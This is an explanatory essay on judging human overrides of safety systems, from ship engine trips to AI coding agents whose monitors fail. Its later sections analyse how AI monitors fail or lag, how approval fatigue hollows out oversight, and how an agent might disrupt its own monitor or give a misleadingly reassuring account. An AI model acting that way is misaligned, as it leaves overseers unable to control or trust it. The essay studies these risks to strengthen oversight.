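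FORRT's online replication record, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists three attempts to repeat this work. One, with 890 people, confirmed the second experiment with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The record classifies the other two, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. The evidence is good, but less consistent than the study's fame might suggest.

Even a modest shift could change a verdict. In Fischhoff's first experiment, hearing that something had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. Suppose the engineer reasonably put the chance of a real oil failure at 10%, and overriding was worthwhile if that chance was below 15%. If the bearings turned out to be dry, a reviewer with the same evidence might put the earlier chance at 18% and conclude that she should have left the engine stopped.

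Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, studied a different error. They told people the probabilities, so that no one had to estimate them, and asked how good the decision was. In the first experiment, 20 American students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 to 3. In one, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and extend his life, but killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the man lived and −0.05 if he died. Across all the matched cases, decisions that succeeded were rated 0.70 higher. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results should count. Seven said no, but as a group those seven still rated the successes higher.

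In a later experiment, students rated choices about bets on a scale from −30 to 30. They rated choosing an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 at 7.5 if the person won and −6.5 if the person lost. The ratings also depended on how a declined bet would have turned out. Students rated taking the certain $200 at 15.1 if the bet would have lost, but 9.3 if it would have won.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the medical experiment online with 692 people and a plan registered in advance. It again found that outcomes affected how people rated the decisions. This is better evidence than the original study of 20 students, though neither study used professional investigators with a file to read.

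### What a result can prove

The result of an override does not show whether it was right. Suppose 100 engineers lose the pressure signal and see a steady ammeter, which in the earlier example left a 10% chance that the oil had gone. Near the rocks they should all run the engine, although about ten will ruin it, and a reviewer who judged by results would wrongly blame those ten. In open sea they should all leave it stopped, but if they ran it anyway, about 90 of the engines would be unharmed, and the same reviewer would wrongly praise the engineers who ran them.

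Sometimes nobody even learns what the other choice would have led to, as NASA's Tom Holloway admitted about the Challenger override.

Results are still useful evidence in two ways. Baron and Hershey note that if a reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad outcome is some reason to suspect a bad decision. Reviewers can also use results to correct the estimates behind later decisions. If a company's engineers override a trip 50 times, each time estimating a 10% chance of real danger, the danger should be real in about five cases. If it is real in 20, the engineers are badly underestimating the risk, even if each of them had a plausible reason for overriding.

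### The operator who obeyed

An engineer who leaves the engine stopped has also made a decision, and the same standards should apply to her. The rocks were near and the ammeter was steady, so running the engine was clearly the better choice. A competent engineer who knew about the rocks and had a switch she was allowed to use would have used it. The automatic shutdown would explain why an engineer in that position left the engine stopped, but it would not justify her decision.

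Courts partly agree. Bozzi cites cases in which they blamed a stand-on vessel for obstinately holding its course after it should have seen that the other ship would not give way. In the Puget Sound collision, the tug's defense was that it had a duty to hold its course and speed while the tanker overtook it. As Austin recounts, the trial court replied that the next paragraph of the same rule obliged the tug to act once the ships were that close. The tug, which had also kept a poor lookout, bore 70% of the blame.

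The law is more lenient with people who follow the rules. A ship that departs from a rule has to prove that doing so was necessary, while courts have often refused to blame a stand-on vessel for waiting until the last moment, even when it later seemed to have waited too long. American regulations say that nuclear plants and pilots "may" depart from the rules, so choosing not to depart does not in itself breach those regulations. A pilot or plant could still be liable for negligence on other grounds.

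This leniency makes more sense for ships that rely on each other to follow the rules than for an engine trip. But a reviewer judging an engine trip should still allow for what the operator had been told. If the company never trained the engineer to use the override switch, or punished the last person who used it, the company deserves most of the blame for a needless stop.

### Questions for a fair review

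Telling people to ignore an outcome barely works, so a reviewer should postpone learning it if possible. A company could remove the ending from the file and give it to two experienced engineers who had no part in the case. They would answer the first six questions below in writing before learning what happened to the ship.

| Question, in order | Records needed |
|---|---|
| What did the operator know, and what else could she have checked in time? | Alarm and sensor logs with times; readings from the other instruments |
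| How soon would obeying the system have caused serious harm? | The ship's position, drift and weather; recordings from the bridge |
| What could she lawfully do, and what had she been trained to do? | The rules for the switch; procedures; training and drill records |
| Would a competent colleague with the same information have considered her choice reasonable? | The answers above, and her own note of her reasons |
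| Did she limit the override, keep watch and end it on time? | The override log, and the names of those who agreed and kept watch |
| Who could have prevented the emergency earlier? | Defect reports, requests for parts, and the decision to sail |
| What happened, and did her decision cause it? | Tests of the failed sensor; a survey of the engine and any other damage |

The fourth question should allow for the time she had and for more than one reasonable answer. If one of the two engineers would have restarted and the other would not, that is good evidence that either choice was acceptable. The sixth question comes after those about her decision so that a neglected repair doesn't affect how the reviewers judge the restart.

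The company should secure the logs and the sensor before anyone repairs the engine, since a technician who throws the old sensor away may destroy the only proof that it failed. If the records are gone, the reviewer has little evidence except the result. An engineer who had good reasons for an override that ruined the bearings may then be unable to show that it was justified.

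## Overriding the systems that oversee AI

Suppose a software company runs an AI coding agent, a program that writes and tests code with little supervision. A second program, the monitor, reads each command before the agent carries it out and scores how suspicious it looks. If the score passes a limit, the monitor blocks the command until a person approves it. An AI oversight system is the people, software and procedures that watch an AI system and can block or stop it. Here, it consists of the monitor, its limit and the people who answer its alerts. The score corresponds to the ship's oil pressure, and the block to the trip.

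People use "human override" both for actions that add protection and for actions that remove it. If the monitor that scores an AI agent's commands stops producing scores, the operator can add protection by shutting the agent down. The operator can also remove protection by letting the agent work unmonitored, or by approving a command that the software blocked only because it had no score. A related problem arises when the AI's own inputs fail, for example because a camera stops working.

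| Act | Example | Effect | Usual kind of override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disregarding or stopping an AI whose inputs have failed | A recruiter ignores a ranking program that has been reading blank CVs | A person's judgement replaces an output with nothing behind it | Cautious |
| Letting an AI continue while its monitor is out | The coding agent works through the night unwatched | Nothing checks what the AI does | Releasing |
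| Lifting a block issued without a valid reading | The operator approves a command that the monitor never scored | Nothing but the operator checks that command | Releasing |

### Disregarding or stopping the AI

European law deals mainly with the recruiter's kind of override. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output in any particular situation, and to bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure.

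The recruiter can therefore override the ranking without an emergency or proof that the ranking is wrong. This is much more permissive than the collision regulations, which allow a departure from the rules only if it is necessary to avoid immediate danger. The looser standard makes sense here because reading CVs by hand takes time but endangers nobody.

Ignoring an AI does not always add protection, though. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a program that marks suspected bleeding on head scans. A doctor who disregards a mark because the scanner has been faulty may be dismissing a real bleed. Article 14 gives her the power to disregard it but sets no test for using that power. She should repeat the scan before sending the patient home, just as a crew who distrust a gauge should measure the tank by hand.

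The requirement for a "safe state" also assumes that one exists. A ranking program can stop safely, but a program that adjusts a sedated patient's medication may have no safe state until a nurse is there to take over.

Article 14 is stricter about acting on an output than about ignoring one. If a high-risk system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, but ignoring a match requires nobody's agreement. EU or national law can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the check would be disproportionate.

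Companies do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), the duties for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, were due to start on 2 August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027. Those for the products covered by Annex I, such as machinery, will start on 2 August 2028. The delay comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation dated 8 July that took effect on 27 July.

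Even when the duties apply, inspectors will find it hard to check compliance. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that the Act requires overseers to be able to override a system, but an inspector can mostly observe only procedure. A company can show that it appointed and trained somebody, but not that this person would overturn a bad output. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and the researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors made with an AI's help to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer. Bauer adds that the ability to override fades when the system is good, presumably because staff get little practice disagreeing with it.

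Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that, to reduce risk, overseers need the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that suit the role. An overseer lacks the power if the stop button isn't connected to anything, and lacks self-control if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.

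A failed measurement leaves the overseer knowing less, but Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to reduce the risk, not perfect knowledge. How much is enough depends on what the overseer wants to do. An operator who knows that the camera has failed and the stop button works knows enough to stop a machine that can stop safely. To let the machine continue, the operator would also need some reason to think that it will behave well without the camera.

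### Autonomous ships

A ship often cannot stop safely, so the new rules for autonomous ships cover in more detail what should happen instead. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) covers cargo ships that can operate, to varying degrees, without people controlling them on board. It took effect on 1 July 2026, but governments do not have to apply it (U.S. Coast Guard, *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface*, 2026). IMO expects to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human*, 2026). In the meantime, governments can test the voluntary version, and in December 2026 a committee will start to plan how they should share their experience.

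In the MASS Code, "override" means any takeover of a function that is running autonomously or remotely. People should be able to override the navigation system from any place where they can control navigation. The override should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it controls. Independence matters most when that system has failed, because a takeover command can't work if it has to pass through a crashed computer.

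An earlier draft required the navigation system to be "capable of being overridden at all times". The adopted text specifies places instead of times. The change may only be one of wording, but it fits the case of a crewless ship that loses its radio link, since nobody ashore can then override the system.

For such cases, the Code relies on a fallback state, which designers choose and test beforehand. Each ship has an operational envelope, a description of the conditions it can handle. If the ship leaves that envelope, it should enter a fallback state and alert the people responsible. One failed function need not trigger the fallback state if the rest of the ship can handle the failure. The fallback state must not create an intolerable risk, and depending on the risk assessment, several independent fallback states may need to be available at once.

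Stopping the engine off the headland would fail that test. Holding position against the wind might pass, but if that requires the engine and the engine has failed, the ship needs another fallback, such as dropping anchor. The Code requires designers to consider such combinations before the voyage, which is better than relying on a single default.

Under the Code, those responsible for the ship should always be able and prepared to take over, and should have ample time and information to do so. But ships' masters estimate that they need about three minutes to reach the bridge and understand an emergency. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to keep a ship safe during those minutes.

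A fast program scans the camera images for anything unusual. When it finds something, it triggers a slower vision-language model, an AI that interprets images and text. This model receives a picture marked with several short, numbered routes, all already checked by the system for open water. It picks one cautious route or has the ship hold its position. The ship follows that choice until the operator moves a joystick, which immediately overrides it. The model can't change the voyage plan.

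Ordinary collision avoidance works from objects' positions and movements, so it may treat a diver's flag as a small obstacle that the ship can pass closely. The vision-language model can recognise that the flag means people are in the water. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, the model's choices matched human judgements better than simple rules did, such as always keeping course, and its choices took the vessel farther from fires. Models that answered within ten seconds retained most of the slower models' understanding. The team also ran the whole sequence, from alert to joystick, on a real vessel in a harbour.

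The design gives the AI very little freedom while nobody is in charge, which is a good principle for any fallback. But the system relies on cameras alone, so it would not help if they had failed. Christensen and colleagues compared human judgements with the majority of three answers from the model. All three answers were based on the same picture, so they could share a mistake. Holding position is a sensible last resort only if the vessel has working thrusters and the weather is moderate.

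### Running an AI while its monitor is out

The Code offers a useful precedent for whether an AI should keep operating while its monitor is unavailable. Under the Code, a ship that loses communication after a security incident should enter a fallback state instead of continuing its voyage as normal, and stay in that state until people can restore a secure link.

A monitor can fail in the same ways as a gauge. It may produce no score, or give every command the same low score. It may also be slow. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a generic AI developer that uses coding agents internally, reconstructing its safeguards from public documents. One of their concerns was a 30-minute monitoring delay. In that time, an agent that issues a command every ten seconds can issue 180 commands. For preventing harm, such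 a monitor is unavailable during the first half hour of any problem, even when it works as designed.

The break-even formula from the engine case applies here too. S is now the extra loss from stopping an AI that would have behaved well, and R is the extra loss from letting a harmful one run. The losses in this table are invented.

| Situation | S | R | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine coding | 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
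| Routine coding on an isolated copy | 1 | 10 | 0.09 |
| Defending a hospital network during an attack | 200 | 1,000 | 0.17 |

In routine coding, the operator should let the agent run unwatched only if he is at least 99.9% sure that it will do no serious harm. If S is the cost of a one-day pause, this threshold covers the 8,640 commands the agent would issue that day, so each command's chance of causing serious harm must be below about one in 8.6 million. To be 95% confident of this from the record alone, the company would need roughly 26 million commands without a harmful one. Because the monitor was on when those commands were recorded, they might be weak evidence of how the agent would behave unwatched.

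Reducing R is usually much easier. The operator could move the agent to an isolated copy of the company's code with no network access and hold its changes for review in the morning. If that cuts R to 10, the break-even probability rises to 0.09, and the company loses very little work.

Now suppose that attackers have broken into a hospital's network, and an AI agent is cutting off infected computers as the attack spreads when its monitor fails. Stopping the agent would let the attack reach the patient records and the laboratory, so S is 200. If the agent has a 5% chance of doing serious harm, the expected loss is 50 from leaving it running and 190 from stopping it, so the operator should leave it running. At 30%, the losses are 300 and 140, and the operator should stop it.

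If he could say only that the probability was between 0.02 and 0.4, the midpoint would be 0.21, slightly above the break-even point. He should then stop the agent unless he could quickly narrow the range or limit what the agent can do. For example, he might let it disconnect computers but not delete files or change passwords. If that halved R to 500, the break-even probability would rise to 0.29, and he could leave the agent running.

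### Lifting a block that has no reading behind it

When the monitor produces no score, the software may block every command by default. An operator who lifts one of these blocks is overruling a safety system but, unlike the ship's engineer, can look at the command that the monitor was supposed to score. If the command corrects a spelling mistake on a web page, the operator can read it in a few seconds. That reading is a new measurement by a different method, like lowering a tape into an oil tank.

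Lifting one block is therefore easier to justify than letting the agent run unwatched, provided the operator can judge the command. He can't judge a command that starts a long program he hasn't read. He may also fail to notice that several individually harmless commands are harmful together. Carlucci and colleagues raise a similar concern about code review, which in their model examines changes one at a time and may miss their combined effect on security.

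The number of blocked commands also matters. If the software blocks 200 an hour, the operator has 18 seconds for each and will soon approve them without reading them. If one blocked command in 10,000 is seriously harmful, 500 blind approvals carry about a 5% chance of letting at least one through, which is 50 times the break-even probability for routine coding. The operator has in effect switched the monitor off, but the log will record a human approval for every command.

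Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that a person in this position can give an automated process "a veneer of human oversight". Gaube and colleagues describe a related danger, an illusion of control in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. A company can avoid both dangers by limiting how many approvals one person may give in an hour and pausing the agent once that person reaches the limit.

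If a monitor blocked a command based on a valid score, the monitor's later failure is no reason to dismiss that score. For example, if it scored a command as dangerous at 2:00 and failed at 2:05, the operator should investigate that command before anything else, because whatever led to that score might be connected with the failure.

### Testing the earlier conditions

The emergency permissions for ships, aircraft and nuclear plants, and the cases where people used them well, suggest five conditions for a releasing override. Applying these conditions to routine coding and to hospital defence gives very different results.

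| Condition | Coding agent left unwatched | Hospital agent left unwatched | One unscored command approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate danger | None; a missed deadline is not a danger | Yes, while the attack continues | Usually none |
| No compliant alternative | Several, such as pausing or using an isolated copy | Depends on whether staff or simpler tools can hold off the attackers | Usually possible to wait for the monitor |
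| Independent substitute evidence | Network logs and fixed limits on commands | Records from network equipment; staff watching the affected computers | The command itself, if a person can read all of it |
| Competent authority | Someone responsible for security, not for delivering the product | The head of security on duty, advised by clinical staff | Someone other than the person who wants the work finished |
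| Time limit | Irrelevant if the other conditions fail | Minutes and a maximum number of actions | That command, once |

Letting an AI write code unmonitored is not a response to immediate danger, so the rules for emergency overrides are not a model for allowing it. The company could still plan for outages in advance, as a process plant plans a bypass, with an approved substitute for the monitor and a limit on how long the bypass may last. Approving a single command that the monitor has not scored is usually not a response to immediate danger either. But an operator who has read and understood the whole command has replaced the missing check with his own, so he needs much less justification.

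The hospital plausibly has an emergency, but the hardest condition for it to meet is probably having no alternative, because disconnecting the whole network might stop the attackers at once. Disconnecting could also endanger patients, depending on the hospital's equipment, so the decision needs a clinician as well as a security specialist.

AI developers' published arrangements do not always specify who has the authority to act. Carlucci and colleagues collated the safety frameworks, reports and laws that describe how developers govern their models, and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. In four cases the documents described an action but named nobody to carry it out, including pausing, restricting or rerouting a deployment. The documents did name someone who could temporarily widen a deployment before an audit, but nobody who could narrow one.

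Carlucci and colleagues stress that developers may have such people but not have published who they are. Their generic developer is a composite, so the gaps cannot be blamed on any one company. Even so, the pattern is the reverse of that on ships and offshore platforms, where stopping is easy and removing protection is hard. An operator who sees something alarming at three in the morning should be able to pause the agent without first finding out who has the authority, unless he is protecting something like the hospital.

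Developers can also lack a measurement before they release a model. They test what a model can do so that they can choose suitable safeguards, but the test can fail. For example, the results may vary too much to rule out that the model could break into protected networks. Carlucci and colleagues require safeguards to match or exceed the model's actual capabilities at all times. Without a usable result, a developer can meet this requirement only by assuming the more dangerous level of capability, just as collision Rule 7 requires an officer who is unsure whether there is a risk of collision to assume that there is. If the only downside is a later release, this is a cautious override and needs little justification.

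The same reasoning applies when a developer has paused a model because its monitor missed something. Restarting the model with the same monitor would bring back the fault. The developer first needs to add a check that covers the gap and test that it does, just as the ship's engineer has to replace her sensor and test the trip before she relies on it again.

An override for an AI should be limited by number of actions as well as by time, since a fast agent can do a great deal in 15 minutes. The limits should also take effect automatically. If the agent's passwords expire after 15 minutes or 50 actions, whichever comes first, the override will end even if the operator is busy with the attack and forgets about it.

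### How an AI differs from an engine

Unlike an engine, an AI agent can talk to the operator deciding whether to restart it, and the operator will naturally ask what it was doing when the monitor failed. The agent may give a clear and reassuring answer, but that answer is evidence that the agent is safe only if a harmful agent would be less likely to give it.

Suppose the operator thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent is doing something harmful. If 99% of safe agents would reassure him, and so would 95% of harmful ones, the reassurance lowers that probability only to about 4.8%. By contrast, the steady ammeter reading on the ship was nine times as likely if oil was reaching the bearings as if it was not. The agent's explanation can still help the operator decide where to look, but he should check it against records that the agent could not have written or changed.

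This also matters for Sterz and colleagues' conditions, because an overseer's knowledge may come largely from the system he is supposed to oversee. If he relies on the agent to summarize the situation, he might have a working stop button but no independent reason to press it.

An operator can usually assume that an engine's sensor failure and its loss of oil are separate events, unless the sensor and the oil system share a part. But an AI agent may have access to the computers on which its monitor runs. It could disrupt the monitor by accident, perhaps by overloading a shared server, and whatever made it do that might be harmful in other ways, so the outage is evidence of danger. If the operator initially put the probability that the agent is misbehaving at 1%, and an outage is five times as likely when it is, the outage raises the probability to about 5%. If an outage is 30 times as likely,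 the probability rises to about 23%, enough to reverse the decision even at the hospital. It therefore helps to find out quickly whether the monitor failed because of a power cut in the building or something on the agent's own network.

A further problem arises if a company replaces the failed monitor with another AI built on the same underlying model as the agent. The two may share blind spots, so the substitute may approve the mistakes the agent is likely to make. Bauer's study of how companies could make credible promises about human backup gives the chance that anyone establishes a failure as θ × (1 − ξκ). Here θ is the chance if the checker and the agent are unrelated, ξ is how far they draw on the same underlying model (from 0 to 1), and κ is the share of the AI's errors that such models have in common.

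In an invented example where θ is 0.9 and half of the errors are shared, an unrelated checker leaves the chance at 0.9, while a checker built on the same AI model halves it to 0.45. Bauer's model is calibrated rather than estimated from data, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. In Bauer's model, checks that follow fixed rules largely avoid this reduction, because they don't depend on any AI model's judgement and their ξ is therefore close to zero.

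Carlucci and colleagues' generic developer has several such checks, including human approval for commands outside an approved list and automated tests that flag changes to limits on file access and bandwidth. These would be better substitutes than a second AI during an outage. However, they detect only what someone specified in advance, so they can confirm that the agent has stayed off the internet but not that its code is sound.

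The largest difference may be speed. An agent that issues one command every ten seconds would issue 18 in the three minutes that ships' masters said they needed to take over. A hundred agents would issue 1,800, which is more than anyone could read in that time, let alone judge.

Manheim and Homewood use "control" for operational and technical measures that act before or while a system runs and can prevent a failure. They use "oversight" for governance and later review, which mostly detect failures, correct them or discourage new ones. Oversight meant to prevent harm must still work through some form of control. They give the example of a fuel injector pump, which works too fast for human supervision, so engineers set its limits in advance. They add that this approach requires a known system and enough feedback, and a general-purpose AI agent is much less well understood than a pump.

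Gaube and colleagues similarly divide oversight into layers. Real-time overseers can halt or change a single output before it does harm, while others study the system's behaviour over days or weeks and redesign it. If a monitor fails but the logs survive, the company loses the first kind of oversight and keeps the second. That may be adequate for code waiting in an isolated copy, which a reviewer can reject later, but it is of little use for messages the agent has already sent to patients. Before relying on logs, the operator should ask which of the agent's actions a person could undo.

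The people who configure the system will make most of these decisions before anything fails. If a monitor has failed and the agent acts every second, the software has to follow some default until a person arrives. The default should be to stop the agent where stopping is harmless, and otherwise to let it continue with fewer permissions. Because this default is tolerable, the operator has time to decide whether to override it.

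### When stopping does the harm

A serious argument against stopping every unmonitored AI is that, when organisations depend on the AI, stopping it causes certain harm to avoid harm that may never happen. At the hospital, a rule of "no monitor, no agent" would switch off the defence during an attack and give attackers a reason to disrupt the monitor. Even without an attack, frequent unneeded stops might lead staff to loosen the monitor's limit, as Viking Sky's engineers did with their alarms.

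This argument is right about the hospital, where the formula also favoured keeping the agent running at a 5% chance of harm.

But S depends on what else the organisation can do. Suppose the hospital's staff could take over most of the defence within a few minutes, so that the loss from stopping the agent would be 40 instead of 200. The break-even probability would fall from 0.17 to just under 0.04. At the same 5% chance of harm, the operator should now stop the agent and hand over to the staff. If the hospital dismisses its security staff because the agent is so good, it makes its emergencies worse and strengthens the case for running the agent unwatched. The override may then be right, but somebody is responsible for having made it necessary, as with the engineer's neglected sensor.

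The people who estimate S may also have reasons to exaggerate it. A product manager, for example, might describe a late software release as a disaster. If R is 1,000 and the chance of harm is 5%, he would have to claim a loss of about 53 to justify running the coding agent unwatched, while the true loss from a day's pause is 1. An estimate from someone outside the project would be more reliable, and better still if it were written down before any outage.

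Where S is high, the organisation should spend money to keep the monitor available. A monitor that is down 1% of the time leaves the agent unwatched for about 88 hours a year. A second, equally reliable monitor would cut that to less than an hour if the two failed independently. A hospital that can't afford this should ask whether it is ready to depend on the agent, just as an airline asks whether an aircraft may depart with an instrument missing.

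The hospital should also switch the agent off occasionally, on a quiet day, to see how well the staff manage without it. The staff will keep up the skills that Bauer expects to fade, and the hospital will learn whether its loss from stopping the agent is closer to 40 or to 200.
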